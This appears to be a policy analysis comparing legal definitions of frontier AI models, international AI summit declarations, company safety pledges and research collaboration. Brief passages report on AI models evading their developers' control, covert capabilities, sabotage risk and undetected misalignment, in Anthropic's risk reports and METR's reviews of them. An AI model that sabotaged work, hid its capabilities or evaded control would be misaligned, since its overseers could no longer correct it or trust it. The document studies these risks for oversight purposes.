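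France and Germany soon pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, but it put off work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The threshold is meant to indicate that risk.

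Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April, tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months and the Commission still hadn't committed to a change. In July the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The threshold seems to have stayed at 10^25, which is the figure in the copy of the Act's Article 51 that the German firm DATUREX had online in August.

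### California's line

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Unlike Anderljung and colleagues' 2023 definition, it doesn't mention danger, and unlike the British one, it doesn't compare the model with others.

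The law addresses danger separately, by defining "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyber-attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A model can therefore be a frontier model without being dangerous, and the law can require its developer to investigate before anyone knows whether the model is dangerous.

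The law then divides frontier developers by revenue. All of them must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates, are "large frontier developers", which must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Revenue doesn't measure what a company's models can do, so a start-up with rich investors and few customers could train a very capable model and have only the lighter duties. The legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but conceded that such companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk too.

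SB 53 also uses "frontier" in its relative sense when it instructs officials to review the definition. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition so that it covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department has to consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would cover them, how simple the test is, and whether anyone else could verify the answer. It can only recommend changes, so the 10^26 threshold stays in force until the legislature changes it.

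Industry was divided over the bill. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists Anthropic among its supporters, along with civil society, labour and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless legislators amended it. Although one leading developer was content with the resulting definition, the industry did not simply write its own.

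### New York changes its mind

New York's legislature originally chose a more elaborate test. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, a model counted as a frontier model if it used more than 10^26 operations and its computing costs exceeded $100 million. A model made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one or its output to get similar abilities, also counted if the larger model was a frontier model and the smaller one's computing costs exceeded $5 million. An earlier Senate version set no minimum cost for distilled models. The main duties applied to "large developers", which had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models.

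The cost condition would have raised the threshold as computing became cheaper, without a vote. The Commission assumed that Nvidia's H100 chip performs 989 trillion operations a second at best and half that in practice. At the practical rate, 10^26 operations take about 56 million chip-hours, which cost more than $100 million only if a chip-hour costs more than about $1.78. Below that price, a developer would have had to use more than 10^26 operations before the law applied. Regulators, however, would have had to check prices as well as operations.

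Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, but wrote in a memorandum that it would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). By then she had agreed changes with the legislature. She signed them on 27 March 2026, and they take effect in January 2027.

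The amendment to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaced the whole article with one whose definitions of "foundation model", "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk" match California's almost word for word. The new version covers fewer companies because it drops the tests for computing costs and distillation and sets $500 million in revenue as the threshold for a large developer. It also covers somewhat smaller disasters, since the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe fell from 100 or more to more than 50.

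The duties changed along with the wording. The first version prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The replacement dropped that prohibition and cut the maximum penalty for repeated violations from $30 million to $3 million. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California usually allows 15 days.

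Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the revenue test narrows the class of large developers and may make it easier to comply in several states at once. The amendments most clearly helped companies that spend heavily on computing but don't yet earn much, and companies that make distilled models, which are cheap copies of powerful ones. They disappointed anyone who wanted New York to regulate those copies. Hochul's complaint about specificity doesn't explain the exclusion of distilled models very well, because the original definition of a frontier model was more detailed than its replacement.

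### A definition kept secret

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, introduced the term "covered frontier model" without setting a numerical threshold. It told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model is covered. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains that they had 60 days, until 1 August, to do so. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates covered models after consulting other officials.

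Under the order's voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model in development is covered. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. Even so, Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary "in form" but with mandatory implications.

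Officials can settle what a frontier model is for the order's purposes, but the public can't find out what they decided. In Star's terms, the NSA has a precise local version of "frontier" while everyone else has only the loose one, so rival developers, scientists and voters can't check a designation or argue that the threshold is too high or too low.

There is a reasonable case for secrecy. A developer can't train a model to score just below a limit it doesn't know, and a published benchmark might show attackers which skills the government fears most. The order also tests what a model can do, as many critics of compute thresholds want, but the only ability it tests is hacking. A model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would not be covered if it was poor at hacking.

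| Text | Test for the model | Is the 1.8 × 10^25 model covered? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose | Competent at a wide range of tasks, with 10^23 FLOP as a guide | Yes, unless it is unusually narrow |
| EU: systemic risk | As capable as the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Yes, unless the provider proves otherwise |
| New York: original | 10^26 operations and $100 million, or a distilled copy costing over $5 million | Only if it is such a copy |
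| California, and New York as amended | More than 10^26 operations | No |
| Executive order | Classified benchmark of hacking ability | Only the government can tell |

### Outlawing traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would instead outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. In November, the magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that this would make existing AI illegal.

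A list of traits is public, and it can cover a dangerous model even if little computing went into it. But the objection is serious because of how the definition would be used. If SB 53 covers a harmless model by mistake, a company has to publish some unnecessary documents, whereas a mistaken ban would take away a product people already use. Loose wording may therefore be tolerable in a reporting rule but not in a ban. Congress has not passed the bill.

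### What the numbers leave out

Every compute threshold is difficult to apply to modified models. If company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and releases it, and company B then trains it further with another 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

In Europe, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If company B modifies company A's model using about 22% of that compute, A remains the only provider. If A had done the extra training itself, the result would also have counted as the same model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, points out that the compute threshold for creating a new model applies only to downstream companies.

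Under California's SB 53, the two amounts of computing together may make this a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold, and neither company reached it alone. The law doesn't make clear whether A's operations count as B's. If they don't, there could be a frontier model with no frontier developer, and nobody would have to report on it.

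Efficient models can also fall below the compute thresholds. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to distil a very large model into a small one. In Europe, the developer has to count the computing used to generate private training data, including discarded answers, but not the computing used to train the parent model. The small model could therefore stay below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP even if it was nearly as capable as its parent, though the Commission could still designate it. No official in California or New York has that power. New York's original bill would have covered the model if its computing costs exceeded $5 million, but legislators removed the category for such models, which left them "not elsewhere classified", in Star's phrase.

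None of the compute thresholds counts the operations a model performs during use, so a copy that answers in seconds has the same legal status as one that works on a problem all day. Yet a model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. A capability test could reveal the difference, but only if the testers let the model use as much computing as a determined user would.

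### Are compute thresholds worth having?

The best argument for compute thresholds is that developers can work out whether a law will cover a model before they start training it, because they plan their computing months ahead. Nobody can test a model's abilities that early. Anderljung and colleagues wanted a model's risks assessed at this stage, and a compute threshold is a practical way to decide who must assess them.

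A threshold is also simple because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number. Outsiders can roughly check that number if they know what chips the developer used. The threshold exempts most universities and small companies without requiring them to prove that their models are harmless.

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and a threshold based on it can err in two ways. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models pass a fixed threshold, which worried France and Germany. As training methods improve, developers need less computing to reach a given level of ability, so a growing number of dangerous models may fall below it. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the ordinary models but also miss more of the dangerous ones, and lowering it would do the opposite.

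A compute threshold is easier to defend as a first filter if the law also provides a way to add and remove models. In the EU, providers can challenge the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. A company under 10^25 FLOP therefore can't be sure of avoiding the stricter rules. California has a fixed threshold and an annual recommendation on updating it. Its rule is more predictable but more likely to become outdated. A mistake matters less there, however, because most of the duties are about disclosure.

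Defining models by capability, as Sexton recommends, would deal with the efficient models more directly. But someone has to choose the tests, run them and decide what score is too high. The June order gives that job to an intelligence agency, so outsiders can't examine the resulting definition.

### Do the definitions converge?

When the amendment was expected, Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* observed that two of the largest American states would largely converge on a framework for frontier models and developers. They converged by copying, so their agreement is poor evidence that both legislatures independently found 10^26 to be the right number.

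The EU and the states both measure training compute, but they set different thresholds. They also cover different harms. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole, while California's definition of catastrophic risk requires mass injury or enormous property damage, much as the vetoed SB 1047 did. Even if the thresholds were the same, an assessor applying EU law would have to look for problems that one applying California law could ignore.

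A federal statute might unify the American definitions. SB 53 directs California's reviewers to follow any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as it is consistent with the state law's purposes, and to aim for definitions that someone other than the developer can verify. If Congress adopted the classified benchmark, the NSA would do the verifying, and California would have to rely on the NSA's judgment of which models were at the frontier.

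## Why do governments and companies sign AI texts whose key words are left open?

Regulators and courts enforce statutes but not summit declarations, so the signatories of a declaration can leave its important words undefined. Governments have issued a declaration at each of the four international AI summits since 2023, and companies have signed pledges alongside them.

### What vagueness buys

Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity", usually credited to Henry Kissinger, for deliberately vague wording that lets parties who disagree sign the same text. In a well-known example, the parties to the 1998 Good Friday Agreement, which largely ended the conflict in Northern Ireland, promised to "use any influence they may have" to get paramilitary groups to give up their weapons within two years. Unionists took this to mean that the IRA had to disarm if its political ally, Sinn Féin, was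 to sit in government, while Sinn Féin thought it only had to try to get the IRA to disarm.

A clearer sentence might have prevented any agreement, but the vague wording delayed the dispute only until the parties had to govern together. In February 2000 the British government suspended the new institutions because the IRA had not begun to disarm. The IRA finished disarming in 2005, about five years late, and the agreement survived.

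The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg described something similar inside organisations in *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984). He disputed the assumption that clearer communication is always better. If managers state the organisation's values vaguely, employees can keep their own interpretations and still feel that they agree. Eisenberg called this "unified diversity". Vague goals are also easier to change, because nobody has to admit to abandoning the old ones. Vagueness lets people deny that they meant something they don't want to defend, and it tends to protect those who already have power.

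The negotiators in Belfast knew they disagreed about weapons, but Eisenberg's employees may not know that they disagree. Both can happen with a summit declaration. The officials who draft it know what they left out, but a voter who reads it later may think governments have agreed on what to do.

### Three declarations

In its guide to the Bletchley summit, the UK government admitted that AI safety had no "universally agreed definition", and the summit didn't produce one. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) calls matters such as fairness, privacy and bias "critically important". Its next paragraph covers misuse and loss of control of frontier AI, with the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Governments worried about discrimination or loss of control could therefore both find their concern in the text. Each country could also classify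 risks according to its "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so China and the United States could sign without agreeing on which risks were serious.

The later declarations have more signatories and less about danger. For Paris, the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the statement with a list of 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. For New Delhi, India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The lower half of this table counts how often certain words occur in each text:

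| | Bletchley, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 28 | 58 | 90 |
| United States and UK | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| China | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| "Safe" or "safety" | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| "Risk" | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| "Frontier" | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| "Voluntary" | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The Paris and New Delhi texts are shorter than Bletchley's, but not nearly enough to explain why they contain fewer references to safety. The drop came after the second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) count 14 references to safety in the Seoul Declaration. Only ten countries and the EU signed that declaration, and China was not among them.

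#### Paris

France wanted a much larger and more optimistic event than Britain's. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries took part, which made consensus harder, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The summit's statement calls for AI that is "safe", but mostly lists the word alongside others such as "ethical", "secure" and "trustworthy". The only risks it mentions are those to "information integrity", and it omits weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. The signatories did, however, praise the earlier summits and note the commitments companies had made there.

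One sentence became weaker in the last few days before the final version. In the draft of 7 February, reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), participants had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In the final version, they only took note of discussions in forums "where AI governance is examined".

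The United States still refused to sign the declaration. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that "pro-growth AI policies" should come before safety, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

The British government gave different reasons. It agreed with much of the statement, but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and too little on the challenge AI poses to national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The complaint about security has some basis, since the word "security" doesn't occur in the statement. A footnote also limited the draft to civil uses of AI, but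 according to that footnote, the two earlier summits had taken the same approach. Britain had hosted one and co-hosted the other.

Four other countries that had been at Bletchley are missing from the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Some campaigners opposed the statement because they thought it was too weak. The Future of Life Institute called it extremely vague and urged countries not to sign it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

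#### New Delhi

India had a working group on "Safe and Trusted AI", but the corresponding part of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". Singh and colleagues report that the working group proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of resources for testing AI systems. It seems to appear in the declaration as the "Trusted AI Commons".

India had settled the wording before the leaders arrived. The 10 February draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) already uses "secure" instead of "safe" and is almost identical to the final version. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* reports that India then delayed the declaration's release by a day to get as many signatures as possible. India had hardly changed the text, so it gained those last signatures by giving governments more time.

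The United States signed the New Delhi declaration, although the head of its delegation had just told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) suggests that Washington could accept the declaration because it is about voluntary and non-binding cooperation. The wording supports this. The declaration contains none of the words "governance", "inclusive", "diversity" and "sustainable", which all appear in the Paris statement. Its verbs are also weaker than those used at Bletchley, where governments wrote "we resolve" four times. In New Delhi, they "take note" of six charters, platforms and playbooks, a phrase the UN General Assembly treats as expressing neither approval nor disapproval.

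Britain signed as well, and its reasons for refusing in Paris don't explain why. The New Delhi declaration doesn't mention global governance, so it is no clearer on that subject than the Paris text. It recognises the importance of security in AI systems but contains nothing about national security. Britain may have wanted to stay close to Washington, though it denied this at the time of the Paris summit. Or it may have seen no point in refusing a text that required so little. Two summits don't provide enough evidence to decide between these explanations.

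American pressure can't fully explain why "safety" disappeared from the declaration. India was the first host from the Global South, and many of the countries that signed were more worried about being left out of AI than about what the most advanced models might do. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), Balaraman Ravindran, who co-chaired the working group, disputes the idea that India abandoned safety. Safety work did continue outside the declaration. Yoshua Bengio came to New Delhi to present the latest International AI Safety Report, a review of the science by a large group of experts.

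People who wanted more were disappointed for opposite reasons. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute called the outcome "another round of generic voluntary" promises, according to the Khaleej Times. In Kratsios (2026), *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, the American delegate welcomed the move from "safety" to "action" and then "impact" in the summits' names, but doubted that the changes were "much more than cosmetic". He thought that international forums still had "a general atmosphere of fear".

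### What is an intolerable risk?

In Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is more demanding than any of the declarations. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, setting thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

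The companies had to decide for themselves what was severe and what was intolerable. They could define a threshold by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards or the setting in which people would use it. They were supposed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". But they had to explain how they chose their thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations, and it had to be possible to check whether a model had crossed a threshold.

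METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes the resulting definitions side by side. Three companies handle biological weapons like this:

- OpenAI's "High" threshold is a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. The comparison is with the tools available in 2021.
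- Google DeepMind's threshold is a model that helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI.
- Meta asks whether frontier AI would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of its catastrophic scenarios.

Suppose a company builds a model that can help a novice make a known pathogen, and a rival has already released one that is just as helpful. The new model crosses OpenAI's threshold, because nobody had such help in 2021, the baseline year. It probably crosses Google DeepMind's too, if the expected harm is large enough. Under Meta's test, the company could argue that its model doesn't "uniquely" enable anything, since the rival's model already offers the same help. If every company argued this way, each release would make the next one easier to excuse.

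The companies also disagreed about which risks were severe enough to include. Google DeepMind's framework covers misalignment, and Naver's covers loss of control. Meta's covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. The frameworks of Cohere and the chipmaker NVIDIA include illegal discrimination. All of these companies signed the same pledge, but their frameworks reflect the old dispute over what "AI safety" covers.

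### Who kept the Seoul promises?

The deadline was February 2025. That month the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had failed to fulfil every part of the pledge.

By the end of the year, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was about AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight companies that hadn't kept the promise, including all three Chinese signatories.

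Publishing a framework was the easiest part of the Seoul pledge to meet. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds and eight included conditions for halting development. A framework without capability thresholds doesn't necessarily break the pledge, which allowed other kinds of threshold. But a framework without any conditions for halting development doesn't address the pledge's strictest promise.

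Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural in such a young field. They were more troubled by commitments so vague that outsiders couldn't predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept them. The Seoul text had asked for thresholds that could be checked, so the companies added some of the vagueness themselves.

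In 2026 the frameworks became fuller, partly because legal deadlines were approaching, but some promises became weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes the frameworks as having "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July. The institute wants Anthropic to reverse changes it made in February in version 3.0 of its policy.

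The direction of the changes is hard to dispute, although the institute campaigns for stricter rules and might be expected to judge harshly. The Seoul text had allowed for such changes by stating that companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", provided the companies explained the changes in public. A company could therefore promise to stop at a certain point, move the point as its models got closer, publish its reasons and still claim to be keeping the pledge, as Eisenberg would have expected of a vague goal.

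### "Pacing" gets some content

The 2026 dispute over "pacing" shows the same problem at an earlier stage. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Because they asked for tools rather than a slowdown, people who thought a slowdown was overdue could sign alongside people who only wanted it to be possible.

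In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), although these competitors rarely agree in public. But nobody had yet specified how long the slowdown would last, what would trigger it or who could enforce it.

Amodei gave some answers in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes legislation that would require leading developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators working inside the company. The government could block a risky training run. A developer with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, so the plan is narrower than some supporters of "pacing" might have wanted.

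David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies were shaping the rules for their own benefit. The charge fits some proposals better than others. Risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a large company relatively little, so they could protect Anthropic from smaller rivals. The waiting period would mainly restrain companies that already have the strongest models, including Anthropic, but if it slowed them all equally, it could also keep them in the lead.

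Altman, Hassabis and Musk gave their support in September, before the November plan existed, so it can't be counted as support for that plan. Someone can sincerely favour a slowdown and still refuse to let officials veto a training run. Only weeks have passed, so it is also too soon to conclude that the coalition has split. Sacks might have opposed any slowdown, however vague, but the November plan gave him specific provisions to attack and the other companies specific provisions to accept or reject.

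### Did the vague texts lead to anything?

One view is that vague texts are a first step, bringing people together and creating institutions and habits before the content is settled. Several things support this. Singh and colleagues credit a "Bletchley effect" with leading several governments to set up AI safety institutes, which could test models without waiting for an agreed definition of "safety". The International AI Safety Report has continued through every change in the summits' names. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, describes Bletchley as the start of an "iterative process of consensus-building".

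Some of the vague words also entered law. The recital in the EU's AI Act about "alignment with human intent" repeats wording from the Bletchley text and attributes the concern to "international approaches". The Seoul promise had a stronger effect. California law now requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for measurable risk tiers.

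But the summits don't account for all of this. Britain had created its taskforce before Bletchley, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before Seoul. The other nine frameworks came afterwards, and the pledge is a plausible reason for many of them. Some of those companies might have published one anyway, to keep up with competitors or prepare for regulation.

The opposing view is that vague texts let governments and companies claim agreement and then do nothing. The best evidence for this is a promise governments made in Seoul. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that ministers from 27 nations had agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, which would fill in the missing definition. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions thresholds. The eight companies without a proper framework also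 got publicity for signing while doing very little.

Each view is right about some of the texts, but how vague a text is doesn't explain which view fits it. The phrase "intolerable risk" in the Seoul pledge was as vague as anything in the declarations, yet the pledge produced more than most of them did. Each company that signed it promised a particular document by a particular date, so outsiders could count who had delivered, and legislators later had something definite to require. Nothing in the New Delhi declaration can be counted in the same way. The separate New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments are somewhat more concrete. The thirteen developers that signed them promised to publish insights into how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages. The title still uses the word "frontier", but the commitments don't address dangerous capabilities.

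A deadline can get a company to publish a threshold without ensuring that the threshold is a good one. California's law requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the EU's code, they define their own tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Governments have thus made the Seoul promise much harder to ignore, but each company still chooses its own thresholds.

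## Do people who share these words work together?

Co-authored papers are better evidence of who works together than summit declarations are. Researchers who work together usually publish together, but a government can sign a declaration without ever working with the other signatories.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used such evidence to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model judged relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

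Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. About 45% of the papers matched only safety keywords, 46% matched only ethics keywords, and 9.5% were "mixed". They scored each author the same way, using the author's combined papers. They then took the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together.

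They found that 83.1% of the links joined people on the same side. If these people had chosen colleagues without regard to side, the figure would have been about half, so the separation is substantial.

However, the figure may describe fewer people than it seems to, because 51% of these authors were mixed. Roytburg and Miller give separate figures of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. These combine to exactly 83.1% if there are only two groups, so the calculation must have either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one group. If it left them out, it excluded the people most likely to connect the two fields, although some may barely connect them, since someone with nine papers on jailbreaks and one on fairness would count as mixed.

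Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and the top 5% lay on 88%. (The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5% of papers, but the results count authors.) When they randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels without changing the network, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the paths and the top 5% on 86.4%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people have very many co-authors, and has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

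Another of their results is better evidence of a divide. A chain of five or fewer co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random, a modest gap of 4.6 percentage points.

None of this shows why the two groups write separately. Specialists in any field mostly publish with people in their own field, and Roytburg and Miller didn't compare these two fields with another pair. They also left out citations, journals, preprints and company reports, so a safety researcher who borrowed a test from an ethics paper would be counted as having no contact with ethics.

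Co-authorship is also a narrow measure of cooperation. Joseph Grinnell needed specimens from the trappers who supplied the Berkeley museum, but they would hardly have appeared in a study of his co-authors. Finding that kind of cooperation requires looking at what groups give each other.

### How well researchers know the words

People can't use a word to coordinate if they barely know it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, mostly academics. A third of them had never heard of "the AI alignment problem" or had only heard of it. The same was true of 63% for "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AIs with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many evidently shared the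 concern without knowing much of the vocabulary.

These figures don't mean that alignment is obscure, because more respondents (43%) were unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and they reported how well they knew each term, not what they thought it meant.

An older survey, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gave machine-learning researchers a broad description of AI safety that included making systems more robust and more trustworthy. Only 3% were "not familiar at all" with it, and 68% wanted the field to get higher priority, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2016. The researchers who ran it warned that different definitions might explain the increase, so some of it could have come from describing AI safety more broadly.

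### Documents that several groups write or use

The International AI Safety Report is a large collaboration that Roytburg and Miller's method would miss because it isn't a conference paper. Contributors to the January 2025 edition included Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned about loss of control, and Alondra Nelson, who wants a much broader idea of alignment. Roytburg and Miller nevertheless cite the report as a product of the divide, saying that such reports focus on technical control and existential risk and largely neglect bias and fairness. That is too harsh, since the 2025 edition has sections on both bias and loss of control.

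The contributors agreed to summarise the published evidence, point out where experts disagree and make no policy recommendations. Like Grinnell's instructions, these rules cover only method. But the people writing about bias needed little from the people writing about loss of control. The report resembles what Star and Griesemer called a repository, from which readers take the part they want. It is better evidence that the groups can agree on a procedure than that they use one another's results.

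The EU's regulatory sandboxes require more exchange between companies and regulators. The AI Act obliges every member state to set up at least one, in which companies develop or test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues built a software tool for sandboxes that helps users match legal requirements to technical tests and puts the results on a shared dashboard (*Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making*, 2026). People still have to interpret the results, because an object detector that is right 99% of the time may be good enough for a security camera but not for a car that has to notice pedestrians. Landa-Oregi and colleagues left a full evaluation with users for later, so nobody yet knows whether the tool helps companies and regulators understand each other.

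A safety case also depends on exchange, because one party writes the argument and another looks for faults in it. The section on misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is structured much like a safety case, with eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claim 3 is that severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". In the four lesser claims that support Claim 3, such misalignment is rated only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion depends on combining them, which works only if the four kinds of evidence don't have the same blind spot. Because the claims are separate, a critic can reject one and ask whether the conclusion still holds.

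### METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports

METR has been such a critic since October 2025. That month, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, then released the report with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

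In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was little catastrophic risk from its models automating AI research. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. METR then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and published both versions with an appendix on the differences.

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covered the August report. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk as of July had been low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

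METR accepted the conclusion and something close to Claim 1, but doubted much of the rest of the argument. This is cooperation without consensus, and it may not last. If the next models are much more capable, METR will lose its main reason for agreeing, while Anthropic could still cite its safeguards and training.

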